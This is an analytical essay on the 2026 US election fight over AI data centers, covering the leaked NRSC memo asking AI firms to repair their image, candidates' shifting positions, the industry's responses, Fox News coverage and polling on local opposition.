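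The moratorium did not put off all of the industry's allies either. Gage reports that Alliance for a Better Future, a pro-AI group that backs Republicans, spent about $1 million supporting Rogers. The group may have thought his position was milder than that of his Democratic opponent, Abdul El-Sayed, who wanted both state and federal moratoriums. Or it may have cared more about how Rogers would vote on regulating AI itself.

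The other Michigan Republican, Rep. Tom Barrett, campaigned on August 18 with House Speaker Mike Johnson, who warned that a broad moratorium was "kind of a dangerous prospect". The next day Barrett began airing an ad in which he said he had "stood up to my own party" and voted against giving tax money to data centers. That vote is better evidence of his position than a slogan, especially if he cast it before data centers became unpopular. His Democratic opponent, William Lawrence, who supported a moratorium, told the New York Times that the ad was "outrageous" and that voters would not accept half measures.

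Barrett also attacked "big tech billionaires", in language similar to the Guardrails Alliance's, and introduced a bill to preserve local control over data center development. From Newsweek's description, the bill seems meant to protect a power local governments already had. It might have stopped Washington from overriding them, but it would not have required any community to refuse a data center.

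### Republicans who acted before the memo

Two other Republican governors had already acted against the industry's interests. In May, Ron DeSantis of Florida signed a law that lets communities reject data centers and is meant to keep other customers from paying the centers' costs. DeWine stopped Ohio's new tax exemptions the same month. Neither man could run for reelection in 2026, so they had little personal reason to deceive voters.

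The timing also suggests that the party did not invent its new position in August. In July, *The right rises against data centers* (Plautz, 2026) reported that grassroots opposition was pushing Republican officials to ask for more guardrails. Its main example was Amy Kremer, a Georgia activist who had come up through the Tea Party and was an early member of Trump's movement. Politicians who change their minds because their voters are angry may be opportunists, but they are not necessarily lying about what they will do.

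There is good evidence of opportunism. An unnamed Republican operative told NPR that "the most popular answer that we've seen" was to allow data centers as long as they paid for their own energy, but also said the country needed them to compete with China and create jobs. According to Weigel, Rep. Byron Donalds, who was running to succeed DeSantis as governor of Florida, adopted DeSantis's positions only after critics attacked him for taking donations from tech companies. Donalds or his allies then spent more than $2.5 million on an ad promising to protect Floridians from data centers that "jack up utility rates".

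Husted denied that he had changed. "It's not really a shift," he told Spectrum News in an interview that MPR News quoted. He said he had always tried to hold the companies accountable by making them pay local property taxes, and pointed to his efforts to have them hire locally. That defense does not cover the state sales tax exemption, which he had helped expand.

### Whether the aim was a Congress that served the industry

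Blaettler's claim about Congress doesn't fit most of these candidates well, because Abbott, Tiffany and Ramaswamy were running for governor. Most of the candidates whose ads mentioned data centers were also running for governor. NPR found that about $32 million of the spending on such ads went to governor's races, compared with $8 million for House races and $5.3 million for Senate races.

Rogers, Barrett and Husted, however, were running for Congress, and in their case the word "guardrails" could cause confusion, because Republicans used it for conditions on data centers while the Guardrails Alliance uses it for safety rules on AI itself. A senator could vote for the national AI rules that Leading the Future wants and still insist that every data center pay for its own power. The three men could therefore have kept all their promises about data centers while giving the industry most of what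 it wanted from Congress. If Blaettler meant this, the charge is stronger than it first appears, because it could be true even if no one broke a promise.

The charge is weaker when it comes to the industry's part in the scheme. Sledge found that AI super PACs mostly stayed out of the contested races that would decide control of Congress. By October, OpenAI president Greg Brockman had pulled a $25 million donation from Leading the Future after pressure from tech workers, according to Curi. That looks more like a retreat than a new way of fooling the public. At least one Republican also campaigned against what the industry wanted. Chuck Gray won the primary for Wyoming's open House seat on August 18 after running ads that promised to "stop data centers" and called for a federal ban, Axios reported.

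Climate Power, a climate group that backs Democrats, made a more careful version of the argument in a memo it sent on August 25 to the Democratic Party's national campaign committees and to potential presidential candidates. Axios described the memo in *Climate group presses Dems to seize on data center backlash*. Climate Power acknowledged that some Republican candidates were now emphasizing accountability for data centers, but wrote that "Trump owns the party's position". Jesse Lee, a senior adviser to the group, told Axios that if Republicans kept the House and Senate, their lawmakers would be an "army for data centers" on Trump's behalf.

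Lee's argument, unlike Blaettler's, works even if the candidates were sincere. A Republican might want data centers to pay their way and still give in when the president asked for something else. Trump made his wishes clear when he told reporters that if he were a governor he "would want data centers so badly". *Backwards and Poor* (2026), from another climate group, Evergreen Action, quotes his August 31 post saying that communities should refuse them only if they wanted to end up "backwards and poor".

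Abbott showed that a Republican could defy Trump on this subject, but he was a governor with regulators to carry out his orders. A House member who wanted to restrict data centers would have needed a bill, a vote and Trump's signature. Johnson's warning in Michigan suggests that House leaders were closer to Trump's view than to Abbott's.

Climate Power had more trouble explaining how Democrats differed. It advised them to unite around three principles: technology companies should pay their own way, data centers should use clean energy, and communities should have a "real say". Republicans were saying much the same, except on clean energy, and Axios pointed out that the White House also wanted companies to keep their costs off other customers' bills. Climate Power answered that Democrats could offer "real, enforced guardrails" or a temporary moratorium. Enforcement is a fair standard, but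 Abbott's halt on grid connections meets it better than most of what Democratic candidates were proposing.

### Democrats who changed their positions

Another difficulty for the Republicans' critics was that prominent Democrats had changed their position in the same way. In June 2025, Gov. Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania said he was "proud" of Amazon's $20 billion data center investment in his state. The executive order he signed on the day of the memo made local approval a condition of building permits, and he promised to stop "predatory developers". Lichtenberg noted that Shapiro's Republican challenger, Stacy Garrity, had accused him of "rolling out the red carpet" for developers. Shapiro then ran an ad calling Garrity the "number one fan of data centers".

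Shapiro changed his position much as Abbott did. Both governors courted the industry in 2025, imposed binding restrictions on it in August 2026, and were running for reelection. Anyone who treats Abbott's timing as proof of bad faith has to treat Shapiro's the same way. Gov. Kathy Hochul of New York, also a Democrat, went further than either in July by ordering a one-year moratorium on the largest data centers.

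Weigel thought both parties were turning populist "only in states where they're looking to take power back", and doubted that their new agreement on tax breaks and electricity would last beyond November. But Abbott, Shapiro and Hochul were all restricting data centers in states they already governed. The doubt about November is more reasonable, and it applies to Democrats as much as to Republicans.

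The parties appeared to behave alike in their advertising. According to NPR's count, reported by MPR News, more than $22 million went to ads from January to August that mentioned data centers and supported Republicans, and more than $21 million went to similar ads supporting Democrats. Most of the ads on both sides argued that data centers got too many tax breaks and drove up electricity bills.

But more than half of the Republican spending was in Georgia, where the race for governor accounted for $12.8 million of the total and Republicans attacked one another over data centers in the primary. Republicans spent less than about $11 million in the rest of the country. Democrats also ran nearly twice as many different ads, 127 to 67, and ran them in more states. The totals are therefore poor evidence that the parties were equally eager to campaign against data centers in the fall. The Georgia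 spending does show that some Republicans thought the issue would sway their own primary voters, months before the NRSC warned the industry about Ohio.

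## The charge that the memo sought to change opinion instead of policy

Other critics objected that the committee had responded to voters' complaints about electric bills, water and tax breaks by asking AI companies to fix voters' "perceptions". The progressive news sites Truthout and Common Dreams reported that request on August 19, the same day as Axios.

### How Truthout and Common Dreams presented the memo

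In Truthout, Zhang wrote that the committee had "begged AI companies to take action against the public's hatred of data centers". After that opening, Zhang stayed close to the memo's text, quoting two long passages and linking to the document.

"Begged" was Zhang's own judgment, though Brown's campaign manager used the same verb about Husted. The committee wrote that the companies "have to fix how Ohioans see them" and described what would happen to the industry if they didn't. That is closer to a warning, as Axios and ABC News called it. WCPO more mildly called the memo a request for help with an "image crisis". Zhang's verb does fit the committee's weak position, since it needed the companies to act before November and could not make them. "Hatred" is harder to defend, because the committee thought opinion was still unsettled.

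Zhang also reported that the committee wanted candidates to focus on ideas such as making data centers pay for their own utilities, so Truthout's readers could see that the memo dealt with more than the industry's image.

Common Dreams used the more neutral word "warning" but left out the advice to candidates. It printed the sentence about fixing voters' perceptions twice, once directly under the headline. It summarized the committee's demand as asking the industry to show Americans the benefits of data centers, although the committee had also told companies to explain "who pays". Someone who read only this article could conclude that the memo was entirely about publicity.

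Common Dreams added material from elsewhere, including a poll in which Americans said they would rather have a nuclear power plant in their neighborhood than an AI data center. It also wrote that Tom Tiffany had come out against building AI data centers in Wisconsin. This overstated his position, because he did not support a moratorium.

### Carlson's argument that the companies were too late

The sharpest criticism in the Common Dreams article came from the pollster Adam Carlson, who had written on social media that charm offensives by tech firms would have worked better "proactively instead of in response to (very predictable) local backlash". He wrote that the companies "got greedy" and that it was now "probably too late".

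Carlson thought the companies had waited too long to try persuasion, which implies that an earlier campaign might have worked. He gave no data, but a likely reason is that people who have already organized against a project will treat the developer's advertisements as part of the fight.

The industry's record mostly supports him. Eight months before the memo, Miller (2025) reported in *Data centers have a political problem* that tech companies and lobbyists were spending millions of dollars to improve the image of data centers after candidates had won elections by opposing them. By May 2026 the industry had also unveiled a campaign to promote data centers in Texas, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). The Annenberg Public Policy Center still found that resistance to local data centers had risen sharply in the four months before its June and July survey, so the advertising may have slowed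 the increase but did not stop it.

The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) attributes the late start to the industry having been built on the assumption that public opinion, unlike land, water and electricity, was not a critical resource. Even in late August, companies were leaving much of the explaining to others. Marc Levy of the Associated Press reported that union members often went to packed town council meetings to answer complaints about data centers, in ways that executives rarely did.

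Whether it was too late to change opinion depends on the deadline. The committee needed Ohioans to change their minds within eleven weeks, and Common Dreams cited an Axios report that tech insiders privately admitted they had no message that could shift opinion fast enough. But the companies expect to be building for many years, so they have more time. Brookings noted that a September 2025 poll found Americans about evenly divided over data centers. Opinion that turned against the industry in less than a year could conceivably turn back, though probably not because of advertisements alone.

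### Hochul's objection

Gov. Kathy Hochul of New York told Axios that the committee's push for better messaging was "tone deaf" and "wildly inappropriate". She did not think it was government's role, and "certainly not the United States Senate's role", to tell companies how to market their products.

Hochul's point about government is mistaken because the memo came from the NRSC, a party committee, and not from the Senate. The committee can advise companies on their marketing much as a consultant can, and the companies are free to ignore it. Her principle is also too broad, since state and federal agencies have long required product labels and punished misleading advertising.

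She could have made a stronger version of the argument. A sitting senator chairs the NRSC, which works to elect people who will vote on AI legislation, so companies that want something from Congress might hesitate to treat its memo as mere advice. But in the published passages, the committee warned that politicians would abandon data centers because voters had, and did not threaten the companies with legislation.

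The complaint that the memo was tone deaf does not depend on who sent it. Hochul had responded to the backlash in July with the country's first statewide moratorium, so she could argue with some consistency that officials should decide what companies may build and leave marketing to the companies.

Hochul's moratorium also gave her a stake in the dispute. She resembled the committee's hypothetical Democrat more than Brown did, although her moratorium was temporary and did not cover smaller projects.

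### Poor explanation or real costs

These criticisms reflect a disagreement about why people dislike data centers. Husted and the committee put much of the blame on companies for explaining themselves badly. Brookings argued that the backlash reflected serious worries about the economy and was "not just a communications problem."

Only 8 percent of Americans who oppose data centers live near one, according to an advisory firm's report covered by Fortune (2026). This finding seems to favor the committee, because most opponents have not had to live with the noise or the view and must have formed their opinions largely from what they have read or heard.

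But when a regional grid needs more power plants to supply data centers, customers hundreds of miles away can share the cost. In June, Democratic legislators in Ohio warned Governor DeWine about a large purchase of power that PJM Interconnection, the grid operator for Ohio and much of the Midwest, planned for the fall. They feared that households and small businesses would end up paying for it, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *Ohio House Democrats Urge Governor DeWine to Act on Data Center Electricity* (2026), and asked for a separate class of electricity rates for large data centers. Their warning was a forecast made in an election year, but if they were right, advertising would not remove the cost.

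Vice President JD Vance also blamed electric bills. He told reporters on August 31 that "probably 99% of the backlash" came in places where a data center meant higher utility costs, according to RealClearPolitics' *Data Center Backlash Becomes September Surprise*. The percentage was obviously a guess, but Vance, who was on his way to campaign for Republicans in Michigan, was describing the problem much as Democrats did.

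Explanation can also do little about the amount of land data centers occupy. Brookings noted that people in rural areas do not want to live beside industrial parks. The proposed Stratos data center in Box Elder County, Utah, would cover about 40,000 acres, or more than 60 square miles, and opponents protested against it at the state capitol in May. Water is a more promising subject for the industry, because consumption varies greatly with the cooling system. A company that can prove it reuses most of its water could offer its neighbors some reassurance.

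Tax breaks are harder to explain away. A column on the conservative site The Blaze said they cost Ohio $2 billion in a single year, far more than originally projected. In March, Innovation Ohio put the cost at $140 million a year, but that figure may reflect an outdated estimate. If the higher figure is right, the $2.5 billion in tax breaks that Brown's supporters attributed to Husted would represent about 15 months of the exemption, rather than the 18 years implied by the lower one.

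The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, reports in *Economic Development* that the few states that have calculated their returns lose between 52 and 70 cents of every dollar they give up in sales tax exemptions. The other states might do better or worse.

The exemption has a respectable defense. The Buckeye Institute (2026), a free-market think tank in Columbus, told Ohio legislators in June that the state had long given manufacturers a similar exemption, and that taxing business equipment eventually raises prices for customers. Companies could make that case to the public, but the committee wanted them to explain "who pays", and in Ohio an honest answer would have to include taxpayers.

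Supporters of data centers can point to Quincy, a small city in Washington State. In The Daily Signal's *Can Trump Save Public Perception of Data Centers?*, an advocate of Trump's policy said Quincy had built a new hospital, high school, library and aquatic center, and that its poverty rate had fallen from 29 percent to 6 percent. Data centers may not deserve credit for the whole decline, and few places could expect the same result. The advocate also said companies would win people over by telling such stories and by being "more responsive" to communities, but stories alone would not persuade a town with higher bills and no new hospital.

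Brookings wrote that data centers had become "a convenient proxy" for worries about AI. People who fear losing their jobs cannot easily stop a company from releasing a new model, but they can oppose a building that needs a local permit. A survey by ITIF, a technology policy think tank, supports this. Most Americans favored building data centers for online banking or video streaming, but support fell when the stated purpose was training AI models. A promise to pay for electricity does little more than an advertisement to address objections to AI itself.

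However, while opposition to local data centers grew in 2026, Annenberg found that Americans' broader views of AI had barely changed. Fear of AI may help explain why so many people disliked data centers in the first place, but rising bills and news about local projects are more likely causes of the increase.

### What the committee told candidates to support

The committee's instructions to the companies fit the critics' description. The committee asked them to explain who paid for their power but did not ask them to pay more. If customers were subsidizing a company's power, an explanation would not have helped until the company changed that arrangement, but the committee did not say so.

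The memo's advice to candidates, however, concerned policy. The first condition in the passage Downs quotes, approval by a local vote, would be severe. About seven in ten Americans oppose an AI data center in their area, so many projects would probably lose. AI companies would not have welcomed learning from the memo that the committee saw an advantage in letting voters veto their projects.

The other condition, that data centers pay for their own utilities, directly addressed one of the main complaints but would not have removed every cost to consumers. Media Matters, a progressive media watchdog, cited experts who said that companies building their own power supply would not end the long wait for new power plants. Other customers could also still have to pay some transmission and distribution costs. The committee's description of its ideal Republican did not mention tax breaks, although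 Brown was attacking Husted over them.

The advice refutes the claim that the committee cared only about opinion. It does less to weaken the broader charge, because the committee recommended these policies as a way to win votes and, in that passage, did not ask Republican senators to pass them. A Senate candidate could also endorse local votes at little risk, since state and local governments make most decisions about where data centers go.

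Candidates for governor had more room to act on such advice, and both of Ohio's had already made specific proposals. Downs reported that the halt Vivek Ramaswamy promised would last until a new law freed residents of communities with data centers from paying for their home electricity. His Democratic opponent, Amy Acton, proposed a "conditional moratorium" to make data centers cover all their utility costs, hire union labor and operate openly. Husted had offered only his bill, which did not require a local vote.

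## How the NRSC, the White House and the AI industry responded

Neither the NRSC nor Husted's team responded when WCPO asked for comment on the leaked memo. Husted's campaign did respond to the Daily Signal, mainly to defend his record and attack Brown's. The NRSC's silence toward one television station proves little, because the committee had nothing to gain from keeping the story in the news and could hardly disown a document that several newsrooms already had.

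### Trump's case for data centers

On August 19, the day the memo became public, Trump said that data centers "could use a little public relations help", according to Axios. The Roll Call transcript, quoted in Brad Johnson's *Led by Trump, GOP Extol Data Centers* (2026) on the climate news site Hill Heat, instead reads "maybe you can use a little public relations help". Trump was speaking at a White House event with technology leaders, so "you" may have meant the companies. If so, he agreed with the NRSC about who had to repair the industry's image. But he did not mention the memo in that passage, and the backlash was already in the news, so he may not have been responding to the memo.

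He spent the rest of his answer promoting data centers. He said that the construction jobs and taxes were "enormous", that many of the buildings were beautifully designed, and that towns that turned data centers down would be "left behind" because plenty of other towns wanted them. His emphasis on construction jobs did not answer the complaint that data centers employ few people once they open.

Trump grew harsher over the next four weeks. On August 25 he told the radio station WABC that communities refusing a data center were "making a mistake". In his August 31 post about "backwards and poor" communities, he warned Americans that they would have only themselves to blame if they killed "the Golden Goose". Axios' *Let data reign* (2026) reported that the post drew rare frustration and confusion from his followers, and judged that it could ruin the way out Republican candidates had spent weeks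 preparing.

The two halves of Trump's argument don't fit together very well. If plenty of places want data centers, a town that refuses one loses some tax revenue, but the country loses nothing because the company builds elsewhere. The country loses out only if most places refuse, and then a town doesn't have to worry much about its neighbors getting rich. Trump came closer to reconciling the two on September 14, when he wrote that Google wanted to build a massive plant in Finland because it found permits too hard to get in the United States.

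The same day, he called the objections "a hoax" and wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers that pleased only China. Sen. Dave McCormick of Pennsylvania went further, saying that China was part of an organized campaign to turn Americans against the technology. The available evidence doesn't support McCormick's claim, though Chinese officials may well welcome the opposition. Berger's study for Media Matters, *Fox personalities blame “far-left activists” and China for driving data center opposition*, cites WIRED's reporting that experts doubted Beijing was directly involved. The social media analysis company Graphika told WIRED that Americans were leading the online conversation against data centers.

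Republican leaders in the House mostly took Trump's side. On August 26 Majority Leader Steve Scalise told Politico that data centers were "good neighbors", that studies proved they did not add to the cost of the grid, and that they were "paying their own way". He spoke as if companies were already doing what the White House had asked them to promise only a few months earlier. Rep. Rich McCormick of Georgia said on Fox News that people were scared of things that weren't real.

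### The ratepayer-protection pledge

The administration's main policy response to complaints about electric bills was a ratepayer-protection pledge that predated the memo. It followed Trump's announcement in his State of the Union address that technology companies would absorb the rate increases their data centers caused. According to Axios, the pledge requires companies to pay for the power generation and grid upgrades their projects need. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed it.

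The pledge would meet one of the strongest objections to data centers if the companies kept it, but no law enforces it. A household that thinks a company has broken it probably can't do much except complain to regulators or a newspaper. The pledge becomes binding mainly when a utility writes it into a contract with the company, or when state regulators approve a special rate for very large customers. Both depend on the states, and some may be reluctant to insist because they could lose the project.

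Accounts of the pledge also differ on how much the companies promised. Axios wrote that it "requires" them to pay. Talking Points Memo's *Thune Tries to Carve Out Lane for GOP on Data Centers* (2026) called it a pledge to "try to keep electricity costs in check", which a company could honor while its neighbors' bills went up. Ilana Berger of Media Matters called the pledge "sparse on details" and doubted that it would save customers money, since the cost of generating power is only one reason rates rise.

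Axios named Vantage and QTS among the companies with projects in Ohio, but neither is among the seven signers. Both build data centers for other companies to use, so a tenant's promise may cover some of their projects. For the rest, Ohioans would have to rely on the state's own rules.

Republican candidates could still use the pledge. According to the New York Times article in The Philadelphia Inquirer, Byron Donalds tried to present his ad against data centers in Florida as standing with Trump, whose administration had proposed the pledge. On September 1, after winning his primary, Donalds argued that America had to beat China in a race for computing power, and that computing power had enabled SpaceX to land its rockets. He had also told voters in Naples, Florida, "I don't want it near your home". These views don't contradict each other, but a candidate who holds both has to say which communities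 should have data centers nearby.

### Britt, Thune and the Republicans who wanted local control

Sen. Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, told Semafor on September 4 that she wanted Congress to turn the pledge into law (Everett 2026, *Britt*). Her proposal addressed the pledge's main weakness and implied that the companies' signatures were not enough, but she could present it as completing Trump's policy rather than correcting it.

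Such a law would be harder to write than to endorse, because federal regulators oversee wholesale electricity and interstate transmission, but states set household rates. A strong version of Britt's law would intrude on the states' authority, while a weak one might resemble Husted's bill, which would only have states consider a new standard.

On September 21, Fox News's Miller (2026), in *Anxiety grows over emerging election issue*, reported that Husted and Mike Rogers, the Senate nominee in Michigan, thought decisions about data centers should stay local. They did not necessarily disagree with Britt, because Congress could regulate who pays for electricity and leave towns to decide what to build. But Britt was offering to address the issue in the Senate, while Husted and Rogers were asking voters to trust local officials with it. By their own account, the office they were running for should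 have little to do with the issue.

John Thune of South Dakota, the Republican leader in the Senate, offered a third message on August 31, the day of Trump's "backwards and poor" post. He told a local television station that data centers "need to be self-sufficient" and take care of their own power and utilities, and that companies "shouldn't be going places where there isn't support for them". Talking Points Memo presented this as an attempt to get around Trump, who had made nuance nearly impossible for Republicans facing reelection. Vice President Vance tried something similar by suggesting that companies should put power back into the grid.

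Thune's position nearly matched that of the hypothetical Republican in the NRSC memo, who wanted data centers to pay for their own utilities and win a local vote. Thune called for local "support", which is a looser condition than a vote because a county board can support a project that most residents oppose. He decides which bills reach the Senate floor, so he was better placed than almost any other Republican to turn his view into policy, but his interview comments did not commit him to doing so.

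Thune's remarks suggested that voters should have a say over data centers, but Talking Points Memo reported that Trump was pushing rules that would make it harder for local governments to get public input on their construction.

### Replies from the industry

The investor Chamath Palihapitiya responded to the memo on X. "This is a powder keg," he wrote, adding that the AI industry had "failed miserably in doing the basics" of selling itself. The New York Times article in The Philadelphia Inquirer also quoted the Republican strategist Ryan James Girdusky, who said the companies "didn't do a good enough job explaining anything."

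Both men accepted the committee's diagnosis. Palihapitiya's agreement is notable because he invests in technology and was blaming his own side. But he also chose the more comfortable of two explanations, since an industry that has sold itself badly can hire better salespeople. If the problem is that data centers have raised people's electric bills, the industry has to spend money on power plants or build less.

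Industry officials told Axios that the fight over data centers would be won locally, with companies expanding job training, community funds and promises to pay for the power, water and infrastructure they use. The same Republican operative who accused the NRSC of shaking companies down thought the companies' communications teams were too used to "fluffy ads" to fight back. The operative suggested a blunter message, that "not a single shovel should go into the ground" if a data center was taking resources from the community.

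Taken literally, the operative's message would commit companies to abandoning some projects. Someone would also have to decide when a data center was taking too much, and a company that made that decision itself would convince few of its neighbors.

The pledge that OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta had already signed was a partial answer. Other defenders made a broader case that did not depend on the memo. The most complete was a six-part argument that the investor Gavin Baker published on X and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, helped spread. According to Axios, it covered water, taxes, jobs, power, the environment and the fate of struggling towns. It came close to the account of costs and benefits that the committee had asked the industry for.

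Baker's strongest point concerned water. He wrote that newer facilities could use much less fresh water by recycling it or circulating it in a closed loop, and that governments should require such systems in new projects. Investors rarely ask for a requirement like this, which would be worth more to a town than an assurance. However, cooling with less water often takes more electricity, which would worsen the other main complaint.

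Baker's argument about taxes was weaker. He wrote that data centers could bring local governments enough property tax to outweigh the sales tax exemptions that critics attack. In Quincy, Washington, they account for more than half of the local property tax base. But the town collects the property tax while the state gives up the sales tax, so a Quincy resident may gain overall while someone on the other side of the state pays for the exemption and gets nothing in return. Servers also lose value quickly, which is a risk for a town that depends on data centers for half its tax base.

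On power, Baker pointed to agreements like the pledge and to special rates some utilities charge very large customers. He also argued that natural gas, renewables and batteries could meet the demand for now, with solar power and storage taking over later. That might reassure people worried about shortages but would do little for places like Millersport, where residents objected to breathing the fumes from a new gas plant.

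### Build American AI's campaign

The largest organized response came on August 31, twelve days after Axios published the memo. Build American AI, a nonprofit tied to the super PAC Leading the Future, announced a pro-data-center campaign that would begin in Ohio, Kansas and Wisconsin. According to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states*, the nonprofit had about $50 million on hand and planned to spend on advertising, research and grassroots organizing, among other things.

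The campaign looks a lot like what the NRSC had asked for. It promoted data centers in general, started in the state the committee was worried about, and had enough money to buy a lot of television advertising. The spending totals for AI super PACs don't include it.

The memo probably was not the only cause of the campaign. A group is unlikely to raise $50 million and plan a three-state campaign in twelve days, and tech companies were already preparing media campaigns when the memo leaked. Build American AI also said it would expand as state legislatures drafted bills for their 2027 sessions, which suggests it cared about more than one Senate race. The memo may have affected the timing or the choice of Ohio, but the group had good reason to start there anyway because Ohio has many data centers and strong opposition to them.

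Build American AI's $50 million was its cash on hand, not a budget for Ohio or for the weeks before the election. The group also created a super PAC, Building the Future, to support state and federal candidates who agreed with it and oppose those who didn't. It said it was focusing on issues for the time being rather than particular races. Other AI groups were similarly cautious in the fall, and Build American AI did not promise Husted direct help.

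The industry group named Colorado, Georgia and Texas as models for other states. It praised Greg Abbott's approach of making companies pay for what they consume, although he had recently paused new grid connections. This praise supports the critics who thought the Republicans' new toughness was harmless to the industry. But the group may not have supported the pause, since a company with plenty of money can accept higher costs more easily than a delay of unknown length.

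The three models also differ on taxes. Georgia exempts data centers from some taxes, while Abbott wanted Texas to end its incentives. Build American AI recommended both and so avoided saying whether the industry should give up its tax breaks, the issue on which Brown had attacked Husted.

### Fabrizio's advice to candidates

Tony Fabrizio, Trump's longtime pollster, sent Republican candidates more practical advice in a two-page memo on September 14. "Unqualified support for building more AI data centers is a losing position," he wrote, according to *Trump pollster gives GOP a data center survival guide* (Isenstadt, 2026). He told candidates never to say that they supported building more data centers, because opponents would use the line in an ad.

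Fabrizio recommended that candidates first agree that voters' worries about bills, the grid and water were valid, then promise to oppose any project that made families subsidize it or harmed the surrounding community. Only then should they say that projects could go ahead if companies supplied their own power and protected ratepayers and local water. Fabrizio thought the order mattered because it "adopts voters' concerns as the approval standard", while a candidate who began with the benefits would be asking people to set their concerns aside.

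Fabrizio also warned candidates against leading with jobs or China, dismissing local concerns, or defending a project before anyone knew what it would cost. Trump did most of these things on the day Fabrizio sent the memo. Fabrizio was helping to shape the party's midterm strategy, so candidates were getting advice from the president's pollster that conflicted with the president's own message.

Fabrizio's poll found that 61 percent of registered voters would allow data centers with conditions and 28 percent would prohibit them. Without conditions, voters opposed more construction by 65 percent to 24 percent. The difference between the two results supports his advice, but it does not show how many of the 61 percent would accept a particular project. Each person could imagine conditions strict enough to satisfy them, while a real project has a specific site and costs.

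Fabrizio's advice differed from the NRSC's in two useful ways. The committee had told the industry to change how voters saw data centers, whereas Fabrizio told candidates to start from what voters already thought. He also insisted that the conditions be enforceable rather than voluntary commitments from tech companies. The ratepayer-protection pledge did not meet that standard, and Britt's plan to make it law came closer. But his conditions did not include the local vote that the NRSC had recommended, so a candidate could follow his advice and still let a data center into a town whose residents didn't want it.

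Fabrizio wrote that the strategy turned a candidate from "a defender of technology companies into the person imposing rules on them". Critics who suspected the party of disguising its position could quote that line, since it describes an image and he was plainly giving advice about winning elections. But he also advised candidates to promise "enforceable" rules, a word that an adviser interested only in appearances might have left out. A candidate who made that promise would be easier to hold to account than one who promised to listen. Husted and Rogers took only part of the advice, since they would leave decisions to local governments rather than impose rules themselves.

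### Coverage on Fox News

Some critics thought Fox News was also helping the party. On August 20, Matt Gertz argued in National Memo's *Echoing Senate GOP Memo, Fox Targets 'Far Left' Data Center Opposition* (2026) that hosts and contributors on the network's main morning show were trying to win viewers over by blaming the "far left" for opposition to data centers. He called them the party's "loyal propagandists". Tesfaye (2026) wrote in a Salon analysis, *Fox News tries to cool conservative anger over AI*, that by late September four more hosts, Greg Gutfeld, Jesse Watters, Laura Ingraham and Will Cain, were pushing back against conservative anger over AI.

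A month later, on October 30, four days before the election, the technology site TechRadar published *Fox News’ pro-data center coverage explodes 420% following GOP warning* (Collins, 2026). A rise of 420 percent means a little more than five times as much favorable coverage. That could be an increase from 5 segments to 26 or from 100 to 520, and the first would be much less impressive. The result also depends on who decides what counts as favorable. A segment in which a host attacks a moratorium and a guest complains about electric bills could be counted either way.

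Even a large, carefully measured increase would not show that the memo caused it, because Fox personalities had been defending data centers and attacking their opponents for months. Berger collected examples from February to early July. In May, the Fox News anchor Dana Perino introduced a report on "far-left activists" targeting data centers and on allegations that some had ties to Chinese financing. In June, Stuart Varney of Fox Business called the left's opposition to AI and data centers "an attack on American success". Fox also had to apologize for airing claims by the investor Kevin O'Leary that China was funding local opponents of his data center project in Utah. O'Leary admitted he had no evidence for them.

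Many of these examples come from Fox Business, a separate channel, so they don't establish how much favorable coverage Fox News itself carried before August. They do show that people at the company didn't need a memo to get the idea. Media Matters' *Fox Business is framing local data center opposition as a threat* had already described a more aggressive tone emerging on the business channel, which had earlier acknowledged some local complaints. In May, an industry representative argued on one of the channel's shows that many of the concerns came from poor communication, the same argument the NRSC made three months later.

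Data centers were also becoming a much bigger story. The election was getting closer, and campaigns were spending heavily on ads about them, according to NPR's count in MPR News. If Fox News had covered the subject five times as often with the same mix of opinions, its favorable coverage would have risen fivefold without any change in slant. The favorable share of its coverage would be a better measure of slant than the number of favorable segments.

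Trump may also have caused the change in what Fox hosts said. He began defending data centers the day the memo came out and continued for weeks, so a host who wanted to support him had reason to join in even without the memo. The memo could have had some influence without any coordination, because Axios had published it. To separate its effect from Trump's, an analyst would need evidence of contact between the committee and the network, or statements from hosts citing the memo as their reason for the change.

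## What polls and the November vote say about the critics' claim

Charlie Blaettler called the AI industry's agenda unpopular, but that agenda has several parts. The companies want to build data centers quickly and sell AI products, while Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. A voter could dislike one of these and not mind the others, so a poll about data centers can support only part of Blaettler's claim.

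### Polls on local data centers

In a survey from March 2 to 18, 2026, 71 percent of American adults opposed building AI data centers in their area, according to Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*. Forty-eight percent were strongly opposed, and only 7 percent were strongly in favor. Gallup had never asked about data centers, so it borrowed the wording of a question about local nuclear power plants that it has used since 2001. In the same survey, 53 percent opposed a local nuclear plant, and that figure has never gone above 63 percent in Gallup's polling.

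Likely voters gave a similar answer three months later. Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026) reports a survey of 1,012 people from June 11 to 14. Twenty-seven percent supported an AI data center in their community, and 62 percent opposed one. The AI data center was the least popular of the eight kinds of projects the pollster asked about. A nuclear plant had 34 percent support, and an Amazon distribution center had 68 percent.

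Common Dreams attributed the 27 percent figure to Echelon Insights, while Gioino (2026), writing for Fortune, attributed it to Gallup. Both are right, because the two pollsters happened to get the same number. Gallup found nine points more opposition than Echelon did, mainly because almost all of Gallup's respondents took a side, while 11 percent of Echelon's were unsure.

In June, Volcovici and Lange reported for Reuters that 33 percent of the 4,531 respondents to the Reuters/Ipsos poll agreed that building data centers at a rapid pace was mainly a good thing, and 64 percent disagreed. On the day the memo became public, Farrell (2026) wrote in *GOP urges top AI firms to do something about the toxic image* that the 64 percent "opposed the rapid construction" of AI data centers. That overstates the result a little, since someone who thought rapid construction did as much harm as good would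 also have disagreed with the statement. In the same poll, 57 percent said they would oppose a data center in their own community.

The best evidence that opposition grew is in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026). The center surveyed 1,320 adult citizens between June 16 and July 19, and 61 percent opposed new data centers in their area, up from 49 percent in February and March. Support fell from 21 percent to 14 percent. The survey's margin of error was 3.5 points. If the earlier survey was about as precise, the margin for the change would be about 5 points, so the 12-point rise in opposition is unlikely to be due to chance.

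Annenberg's 49 percent and Gallup's 71 percent come from roughly the same weeks, so much of the difference must come from how the pollsters asked the question. Annenberg let respondents say they neither supported nor opposed a data center, and a quarter did so in the summer. Comparing Gallup's March figure with Annenberg's July figure would give the false impression that opposition had fallen.

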